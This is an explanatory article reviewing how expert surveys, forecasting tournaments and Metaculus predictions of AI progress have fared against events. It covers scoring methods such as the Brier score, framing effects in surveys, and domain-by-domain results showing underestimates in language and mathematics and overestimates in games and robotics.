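# Has AI progress beaten expert forecasts? The record by domain

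## How AI forecasts are recorded and scored

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence systems will be able to do a given thing, or how well they will do it by a given date. People have made such predictions since the 1950s, mostly in lectures and interviews. Researchers began collecting them systematically around 2009, through surveys of AI experts, and have since added forecasting tournaments and public websites where anyone can enter a probability and receive a score.

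Many people who follow AI say that advances keep coming sooner than experts expect. Testing that claim requires dated forecasts that identifiable people recorded before the event. The claim holds only if advances came earlier than forecast more often, or by a wider margin, than chance would explain.

Judging whether AI progress beat expectations requires a recorded forecast, because even a fast rise in a score may have been predicted. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with automatically checkable answers, the best AI score was 2% when one group of forecasters began forecasting. It jumped to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model and ended 2025 at about 41%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the group's median forecast was 40%.

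Even good forecasts of dates should be too early about as often as they are too late. Events given a 50% chance of happening before 2030 should happen by then about half the time, so one early arrival proves little. If ten such forecasts were independent, eight or more early arrivals would occur by luck only about 5% of the time. But AI forecasts are rarely independent, because one model can raise scores on several tests. For example, the o3 model that raised the FrontierMath score also raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, from 55% to about 72%. Ten early arrivals may therefore include only two or three separate surprises.

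### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster can predict a quantity, such as a year or a test score, or give the probability that something will happen by a fixed date. A group's median forecast is the middle one when its forecasts are sorted, so a few extreme answers barely change it. Resolving a question means deciding what happened, under the terms set when the question opened.

The Brier score is the usual measure for probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The example below uses two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, and three invented questions.

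| By the end of the year, will… | Outcome | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an AI reach 80% on a coding test? | Yes (1) | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| a driverless taxi service open in a named city? | No (0) | 40% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.49 |
| an AI beat the champions at a named video game? | Yes (1) | 30% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.27 | | 0.22 |

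Ben wins, with a score slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Ana's is slightly worse than that, though three questions are far too few to show skill. People disagree about how far below 0.25 a score must fall to be impressive. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has defended a Brier score of 0.207 on AI questions against critics who called it close to chance.

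The Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster expected too much or too little. Ana's probabilities averaged 43% and Ben's 73%, while two of the three events (67%) happened. Ana expected too little and Ben slightly too much, but you can't tell that from their scores of 0.27 and 0.22. Judging whether AI progress has beaten forecasts therefore requires other measures, which show the direction of the errors.

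The signed error gives the size and direction of a miss. A forecast of 2030 for something that arrived in 2026 underestimates AI progress by four years, and a forecast of 70% on a test where the best system reached 60% overestimates it by ten points. Where forecasters gave probabilities, it makes sense to also report the probability they gave to the actual outcome, which roughly measures how much that outcome surprised them. A low figure, such as 10%, means they were surprised.

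That probability is easy to understand, but using it as a score rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die. A forecaster who knows the die is fair should put about 17% on a six. If her score is the probability she gave to the actual result, she averages 0.72 by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if the best strategy is to report what one believes. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score behind Metaculus' own rankings, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong.

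The probability a forecaster gives to the actual outcome also depends on how finely the question divides the possibilities. Someone with no idea which of ten bands a test score will fall in can do no better than put 10% on each. A low probability on such a question therefore means less than the same probability on a yes-or-no question.

### The main records

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and academic colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. In May and June 2016, the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (21%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the other two surveys. In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers replied (17% of those contacted).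 In October 2023, 2,778 replied (15%), drawn from six conferences and journals instead of two. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks, 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. They also estimated when there would be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Each respondent saw only some of the tasks. In 2016 some milestones drew as few as 24 answers, against about 250 each in 2023, so the older dates are noisier. To get each published date, the researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reaches 50%. Extreme views affect this date more than they would affect the median answer. A bigger problem for scoring is that the surveys have no procedure for deciding when a milestone has been reached. In 2023 AI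 Impacts repeated the old tasks whether or not the team thought AI could already do them, and anyone comparing the forecasts with events has to make that judgment.

Anyone with an account can forecast on Metaculus. Moderators vet the questions, and only the site's administrators can resolve them. Questions may call for a yes or no, a number or a date. The "community prediction" is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it changes as people revise their forecasts. A Metaculus prediction therefore means little without its date, because an event is much easier to forecast a week ahead than three years ahead.

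The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts were chosen for their knowledge of a field such as AI or nuclear risk, and the superforecasters for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two numbers, but this must be an error because 88 superforecasters answered a question on AI and extinction. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate. The tournament rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

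By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the next batch is due to resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the human forecasts with two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. Across all subjects combined, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Trend extrapolation is still a useful baseline, because an expert forecast adds nothing if it is less accurate than extending the trend.

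AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people for its 2025 survey, mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. They answered eleven questions about what would happen by the end of 2025: five on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems), four on the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its own models, one on AI company revenue and one on public concern. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, given the same definition, gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Because the AI Digest group already expected very fast progress, an underestimate by them is stronger evidence that AI outpaced forecasts than the same underestimate by sceptics.

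The newest record is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists, who answer new questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside them. Most of LEAP's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. On many questions, panelists give low, middle and high figures to record their uncertainty.

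Most LEAP questions concern 2030 or 2040, so most of the panel's forecasts cannot be scored yet, but one short-term forecast dated quickly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest "80% time horizon" any AI would reach by the end of that year. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR, which runs the benchmark, published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

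These forecasts provide less evidence than the number of respondents suggests. Only some of the tournament's 38 resolved questions concern AI; others concern carbon capture and nuclear weapons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that AI models largely drafted and people checked, lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. A survey of 2,778 people measures opinion precisely, but it gives only one aggregate forecast per question to compare with events.

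### How a false pattern can arise

People repeat the forecasts that turned out badly wrong, such as a professor's remark that some feat was a century away when a machine has since performed it, or an executive's promise of self-driving cars by next year. They stop repeating the ones that were about right. A collection of quotations can therefore show that experts have sometimes been badly wrong, but not how often. Measuring how often requires someone to fix the list of questions before the answers are known and then score every one, including those with unremarkable results.

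Reviewing only the milestones that have already arrived can make accurate forecasts look too slow. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of ten milestones a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. At the end of 2027, three have arrived, all before their median date. A reviewer who looks only at those three finds three forecasts that underestimated progress and none that overestimated it. The other seven milestones may still run late, but none can count as late before 2031. A fair review would compare the number of arrivals by the end of 2027 with the number the forecasts implied for that date. Both are three, so the forecasts show no error.

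Metaculus faces the same asymmetry. A question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes at any time, but No only in 2030. A forecaster could exploit this by entering nearly 100% at the start and lowering the figure as the deadline approached. Metaculus prevents this by averaging each score over the question's whole scheduled life, counting any time after an early resolution as zero. Reviews of AI forecasts seldom include a comparable correction.

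When a question's resolution terms are vague, people who already believe that AI is arriving early or late will interpret them to fit that belief. Metaculus treats the terms somewhat like a legal contract. Its administrators rule a question Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear and annul it if events overturn one of its assumptions. Neither kind of question is scored. AI Digest lost a question this way when OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks it grades. Reported results can also change for numerical questions. Epoch AI first gave the 2025 result on OSWorld, a test of computer use, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the underestimate.

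Forecasts also differ in whether they concern feasibility (whether a system can do a task at all) or deployment (whether it is in regular use). AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build the system within a year if it chose to. The 2016 researchers' date of 2027 for truck driving is therefore a feasibility forecast. LEAP's question about the share of US ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide in 2030 is about deployment, so the answer depends on regulators, costs and fleet size as well as software. Scoring the 2016 forecast by counting driverless trucks on the road could make a sound judgement of ability look like an overestimate. Scoring a forecast of everyday use by a laboratory demonstration produces the opposite error, a false underestimate.

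Inaccurate starting figures can also skew forecasts. AI Digest told its respondents that the leading AI companies had combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion, a number that relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. A respondent who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14 billion instead of $19 billion, a $5 billion error caused by the questionnaire. LEAP had a similar problem with the share of US work hours that generative AI assists. It gave panelists a baseline of 2%, but a later version of the underlying study implied about 4%.

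### How wording moves the answer

A survey can ask when something will happen by fixing the probability ("by what year is there a 50% chance?") or by fixing the year ("what is the chance by 2043?"). A consistent person's answers to both questions would lie on the same curve of probability over time, but AI researchers' answers depend on which question they get. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, those who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. If HLMI arrived in 2048, the first group would have been eight years too early and the second nine years too late, with the difference due purely to how the question was asked.

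Grace and colleagues had already found the effect in 2016, in all of their prediction questions. They called the two forms of question logically equivalent, found no clear guidance on which gives more accurate forecasts, and averaged the answers. Later rounds did the same, so the headline dates combine two sets of answers that disagree.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecasts even more. Some respondents estimated when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. Although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, in 2023 the 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that people asked about occupations had first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, and that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would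 continue without major disruption. Whatever the cause, a gap of 69 years makes it unlikely that respondents simply report a definite date they already have in mind. Because the forecasts are so sensitive to phrasing, an error of five or ten years on a distant milestone is weak evidence of how well researchers understand AI.

LEAP's first survey led to a dispute over wording. Panelists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would pick each one as the best match when that date came. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. When Murphy and colleagues first published the results, they presented these figures as probabilities and wrote of a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

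Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a panelist might think rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it comes and 10% to see it even if it does not. Her best estimate of the vote share would be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, although her probability of rapid progress is 20%. Another panelist with quite different beliefs could also reach 26%. It is also unclear whether everyone answered the question as written. At least one participant said publicly that he had misread it, and the researchers' own summary had made the same mistake.

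The critics also complained that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose. Even that scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. One of the LEAP researchers, who was not speaking officially for the institute, replied that panelists who expected slower progress could still pick the slow scenario as "best matching", and added that some people thought it had already come true. That reply is reasonable, but it also means that panelists disagreed about the present as well as the future, and their answers can't be used to separate the two disagreements.

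The institute conceded the point about probabilities and by early December 2025 had corrected the text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the design because a vote in 2030 can be scored, whereas "was progress rapid?" has no agreed answer. The defence has some merit, since no one can tell whether experts were right if a question can't be scored. But the 23% should not be included in any tally of how likely experts thought rapid progress was. For its 2026 question on artificial general intelligence, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The answer is a probability, although the event is still a vote.

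## What surveys covering many kinds of task show

Surveys that cover many domains make it harder to pick only the domains that support a claim that experts underestimate AI, or that they overestimate it, because the organisers chose the tasks before anyone knew the results. The best test so far is AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Most of the dates that experts forecast in it have now passed.

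### The 2016 forecasts after six years

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities scored all 32 forecasts. He used only the respondents who had named years, and took their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each task becoming feasible. Because the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year, he compared the probabilities for late 2021 with what developers had publicly achieved by February 2023.

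The forecasts implied about nine achievements, and Levermore counted ten. Many verdicts were debatable, so he gave a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. The Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both figures) if every date had been 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. On this evidence, the researchers as a group were neither too cautious nor too optimistic.

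The score depends heavily on a few verdicts. Levermore's first version of the post gave 0.19. He then reversed two verdicts after a reader objected, deciding that AI had not beaten the best players at the strategy game StarCraft 2 but could explain its moves in games. The StarCraft change had no effect on the score, because a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 either way. Levermore rounded each probability down to 10%, 50% or 90%, so explaining moves counted as a 10% forecast. Reversing that verdict raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks. High-school essays were also a 10% forecast, and Levermore calculated in the comments on the post that counting them as achieved would raise the score again, to 0.24.

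The researchers predicted the number of achievements well, but were not much good at predicting which tasks would come first. Their score of 0.21 was barely better than the 0.22 they would have got by giving all 32 tasks the same 29% chance, which implies the same total of nine. Levermore took a more favourable view, because shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Shuffling also attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks, so it is easier to beat than a flat guess.

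Levermore concluded that AI had advanced faster than the researchers forecast in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Some of the apparent slowness may reflect a lack of interest from labs. Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, was one of the two tasks the researchers expected soonest, and Levermore thinks it remained unbeaten mostly because no lab seriously tried. Other outstanding tasks included learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry, and mastering Go with no more practice than a human gets. Levermore guessed that if leading labs had attempted these three and Angry Birds a year earlier, there was a 40–50% chance that they would have managed two of the four.

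### The same forecasts after ten years

Ten and a half years after the survey, 21 of the 32 median dates have passed. The dates in the table below come from Grace and colleagues, who combined the answers to both forms of the question, except the date for grouping unfamiliar pictures, which comes from Levermore's figures. The third column gives Levermore's verdicts.

The verdicts for December 2026 are editorial judgements made for this table, and another judge would change several. "Yes" means AI can do the task. "Probably" means existing systems are close enough that a leading lab could very likely build one that does the task within a year. "Unclear" means related results exist but differ too much from the task to settle whether AI can do it, and "not shown" means no system appears to have done the task publicly.

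| Task | Median date | February 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language and speech** | | | |
| Translate a newly discovered language using one bilingual document | 2033 | No | Unclear |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films | 2026 | No | Probably |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2024 | No | Yes |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | No | Probably |
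| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical human | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Read text aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 2025 | No | Probably |
| Look up simple facts online better than an expert | 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions online better than an expert | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Give good answers to factual questions with no settled answer | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
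| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No | Not shown |
| **Images and music** | | | |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object | 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it | 2025 | No | Probably |
| Turn a short video into a realistic video from a new angle | 2028 | Yes | Yes |
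| Compose and produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | No | Probably |
| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 2027 | No | Probably |
| **Mathematics, code and science** | | | |
| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | No | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US student mathematics contest | 2050 | No | Yes |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | 2022 | Yes | Probably |
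| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | No | Probably |
| **Games** | | | |
| Beat the best Go players with only as much practice as they have had | 2034 | No | Not shown |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | No | Not shown |
| Match a novice at a random computer game within ten minutes | 2028 | No | Unclear |
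| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | No | Not shown |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | No | Yes |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2023 | No | Unclear |
| Explain a program's moves to a layperson | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| **Robots** | | | |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No | Not shown |
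| Beat the fastest humans in a 5 km street race on two legs | 2028 | No | Probably |
| Assemble any Lego set with general-purpose hardware | 2024 | No | Not shown |

Many of the "probably" verdicts depend on comparisons that developers seldom publish, such as whether customers find a machine more annoying than a bank clerk. The theorem task also requires AI to come up with the theorems. People have mostly supplied the problems so far, but proving the results looks harder. The Atari verdict differs from Levermore's because in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 program beat the human testers' scores on all 57 games in the standard set. The verdict would be "no" if "all Atari games" means every game ever made for the console.

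Tasks whose forecast dates are still in the future can be early but not yet late, so the fair comparison is between the number of tasks achieved and the number that the 2016 forecasts implied would be achieved by December 2026. Levermore's figures allow a rough estimate of the second number. For simple Python, for example, the forecasts gave a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. A straight line between the last two points gives a 52% chance within ten and a half years. Doing the same for every task, with 90% as the maximum, and adding up the chances gives the totals below.

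| Domain | Tasks | Achievements implied | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and speech | 11 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Images and music | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Games | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Robots | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 32 | 19 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The overall result depends on whether the "probably" verdicts count. If they do, AI has achieved 23 tasks against the 19 that the forecasts implied, so respondents modestly underestimated progress. If they don't, AI has achieved 14, and respondents overestimated it. The 19 may also be too high, because it leaves out respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, and they tended to expect slower progress. For example, respondents who named years gave AI an even chance of producing a Top 40 song within ten years, while those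 who gave probabilities put the chance at 27.5%. But when Levermore compared the two question formats on ten tasks, asking for probabilities gave later forecasts on only five, the same on three and earlier on two.

The differences between domains are firmer. Mathematics, code and science beat the forecasts even on the strict count, and games fell short even if both unclear tasks are counted as achieved. All five tasks that have passed their median date without a "yes" or "probably" involve games or robots. But the games result is weaker evidence about what AI can do than it seems because, as Levermore noted, the forecasts were for what a lab could build if it chose to, and few labs are interested in Angry Birds. If AI could also have mastered that game and StarCraft by now, games would be roughly on forecast. Only three tasks involve robots, too few to show much. Running may have come early,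 while laundry and Lego came late.

The two largest errors on the list are both underestimates of AI progress in mathematics. AI matched the best Putnam entrants at least 24 years before the median forecast date, and it began proving publishable theorems about 33 years before the median date for that task. No task is yet more than about seven years late, partly because too little time has passed for larger errors in that direction. A forecast made in 2016 can't be 24 years late until 2040 at the earliest.

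### Did the 2016 researchers just get lucky?

AI Impacts put the same 32 tasks to a mostly new group of researchers in the summer of 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared the forecasts from both surveys with what he and other judges thought AI had achieved by mid-2023. The 2016 forecasts were too early for six tasks and too late for six. He found this accuracy "mind-boggling" until he looked at the 2022 forecasts, which were too late for nine tasks and too early for none.

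The fact that nine tasks came early and none came late proves little by itself. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no task could have missed its date by mid-2023. The probabilities are much stronger evidence, because the researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so early.

AI had already done some of those tasks when the researchers were surveyed in 2022. Their median date for AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series was 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten professional players, including a World Series champion, in 2019. They expected AI to group unfamiliar pictures and write simple Python in 2025, although Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

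The researchers' forecasts were also too long for five tasks that nobody had publicly done when they answered. The median forecasts for these tasks ranged from four to ten years, but in the judges' view AI first managed them with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about four months after the survey closed. Alexander used these tasks to test whether the researchers had misread the questions, since people who see a finished task on a list of future milestones may assume that the question means something harder. That explanation doesn't apply to these five, because they weren't publicly known to be finished.

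A reader of Levermore's post concluded that the 2016 researchers had done well by luck. Alexander suggests that people may have a habitual answer for each level of difficulty, such as three years for something that sounds easy and five to ten for something harder. They look prescient if AI then takes about that long, but foolish if they give the same answer six years later. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical task moved back by three years. It would have moved back by six if respondents had always named the same number of years, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind.

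The ten-year results give this explanation some support. The 2016 forecasts were fairly accurate in total, but only because underestimates of progress in mathematics and music offset overestimates in games and robotics. If the 32 tasks had included more mathematics and fewer games, the same researchers would have looked far too cautious.

But the 2022 group gave much earlier dates for the two tasks that the 2016 researchers had misjudged most badly. Its date for the Putnam math competition was 2027, 24 years earlier than the 2016 forecast and close to correct. Its date for publishable theorems was 2037, 29 years earlier. The 2022 forecasts were therefore worse on language tasks that AI was about to master and better on the distant ones.

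Defenders of the 2022 answers can also point to the tasks' wording, since two careful readers often disagreed about what a task required. In the survey's Python task, the system is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples. Levermore took this to limit what a user may tell the system. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought that language models failed the test because they had seen sorting code in training. Someone who reads the tasks as strictly as Stein-Perlman could sincerely have answered in 2022 that several had not yet been achieved. The poker task, for example, specifies a World Series tournament, which is not the same as the matches that Pluribus won.

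Respondents may also have taken "feasible" to mean a finished, reliable product, which would explain some late dates but doesn't make them right. Under the survey's definition, the ChatGPT tasks were feasible on the day the researchers answered, so the correct forecast was zero years. The same definition makes the 2016 group's forecasts look better, because AI might have been able to beat Angry Birds by the forecast date if anyone had tried. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys says the team tested questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which should have caught the worst misunderstandings. Different readings probably explain some of the 2022 errors, but hardly a ten-year forecast for something four months away.

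### How forecasts moved after ChatGPT

Researchers have moved some forecast dates earlier and others later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a late 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, the dates for several near-term milestones had moved closer since 2016. But when Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks from 2016 with those in their 2022 and 2023 surveys, 15 had moved later and three earlier. A forecast date can move later even when a task is on schedule, if respondents keep placing it a few years ahead.

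The release of ChatGPT reversed some of the slippage. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 of the 32 dates moved earlier and 11 later, with an average change of one year earlier. In Grace and colleagues' tests of each task, only seven of the 32 shifts were significant at the 5% level, and one or two would be expected by chance. Five of the seven involve language or speech, including writing a bestseller (about six years earlier) and answering questions with no settled answer (about five years earlier). The dates for StarCraft, Angry Birds and Lego moved by less than half a year. Researchers apparently revised their forecasts mainly for tasks that ChatGPT did well.

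The 2023 survey's forecasts for mathematics were much too long. Respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems. In answer to a new question, they expected it to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI systems did both by 2026. The 2023 survey had far more respondents than the 2016 one, and they had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, so neither a small sample nor ignorance of language models can explain the error.

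### Forecasts on Metaculus

In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on Metaculus, which draws a different kind of forecaster. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions about AI progress, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of the 69 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023.

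Each question asked for a number, and forecasters gave a probability distribution over the possible values. The analysis measured bias by where the true value fell in that distribution. If forecasters had no bias toward high or low values, the true value should fall below the forecast median about half the time, in the bottom tenth about a tenth of the time, and so on. The true values followed this pattern across all 69 questions, so forecasters in this tournament showed no general tendency to expect too much or too little.

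The categories told a different story:

| Category | Example | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on an image or text test | Underestimate |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best chip | Overestimate |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Overestimate |
| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slight overestimate, consistent with no bias |

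The tournament's questions on computing and paper counts are weak evidence that AI's practical effects fell short of forecasts. The analysis raises the possibility that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, but it also gives reasons for doubt. One computing measure covered the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. The benchmark result is more relevant, and it agrees with the survey evidence on language and mathematics. Most of the questions also resolved before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the tournament provides little evidence about the period since.

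The forecasts were only moderately accurate. About 70% did better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and treating all values as equally likely scores zero. Either the AI questions were unusually hard or the tournament attracted less careful forecasting, despite the prizes. When forecasters expected too much, they were often far off. The true value was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of their distribution than between the 10th percentile and the median.

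Forecast accuracy did not change with the time between a question's closing and its resolution. That time ranged from under a year to about two years, which is too short to show whether forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead are equally good. Accuracy was also no higher on questions with more forecasters, perhaps because every question had at least 25.

Other reviews of Metaculus have not found a general underestimate of AI progress either. A July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A smaller tournament in late 2019 and early 2020, which included leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, showed no bias on its 34 resolved questions, though these were too few to compare categories.

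## Language tests and mathematics

In the surveys and tournaments that cover many domains, forecasters most clearly underestimated progress in language and mathematics. Several smaller contests and panels asked for scores on named benchmarks by fixed dates, so their results show these errors test by test. Their forecasts include some of the worst misses on record, but also a few that were close to correct.

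### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accuracy. He asked them to predict the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each date.

Two of the benchmarks concern language and mathematics. MATH consists of competition problems that the system must solve without a list of answers to choose from. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams in specialised subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. Two others test vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video, and Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests how well it can classify small pictures that have been subtly altered to fool it.

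| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Underestimate |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Underestimate |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slight underestimate |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Overestimate |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges that forecasters had been 90% sure would contain them. The other two results fell inside theirs. Steinhardt found the shortfall on adversarial CIFAR-10 worrying because it suggested that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its robustness.

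The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and few people expected it to rise quickly. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy improved very slowly as models grew, and concluded that larger models alone would not be enough. At least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because AI was so far from solving it. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score as high as 52% by 2025, a level AI almost reached three years early.

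The size and direction of the error in the MATH forecast depended on a single day. Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had waited until 1 July, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Later scores confirmed that progress was much faster than forecasters had expected.

Weak incentives might explain some of the error. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person for each forecast. Hypermind also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities on some questions. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, thought the MATH result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even without this limit. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group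 with a strong record, which used software that allowed any distribution. The 2022 MATH result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The forecasters' confidence is harder to excuse. When they made their predictions, researchers had reported MATH results for only a couple of language models and had not yet tried prompting the models to reason step by step. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. A low score on a new benchmark may only mean that nobody has worked on it much, so the forecasters should have given a large jump more than a negligible chance.

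### The later rounds

The original forecasts for later years were also far too low. In August 2021 the forecasters expected a MATH score of 21% in 2023 and 31% in 2024. The best eligible score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. A LEAP panelist quoted by Murphy and colleagues put the 2024 score at 90%.

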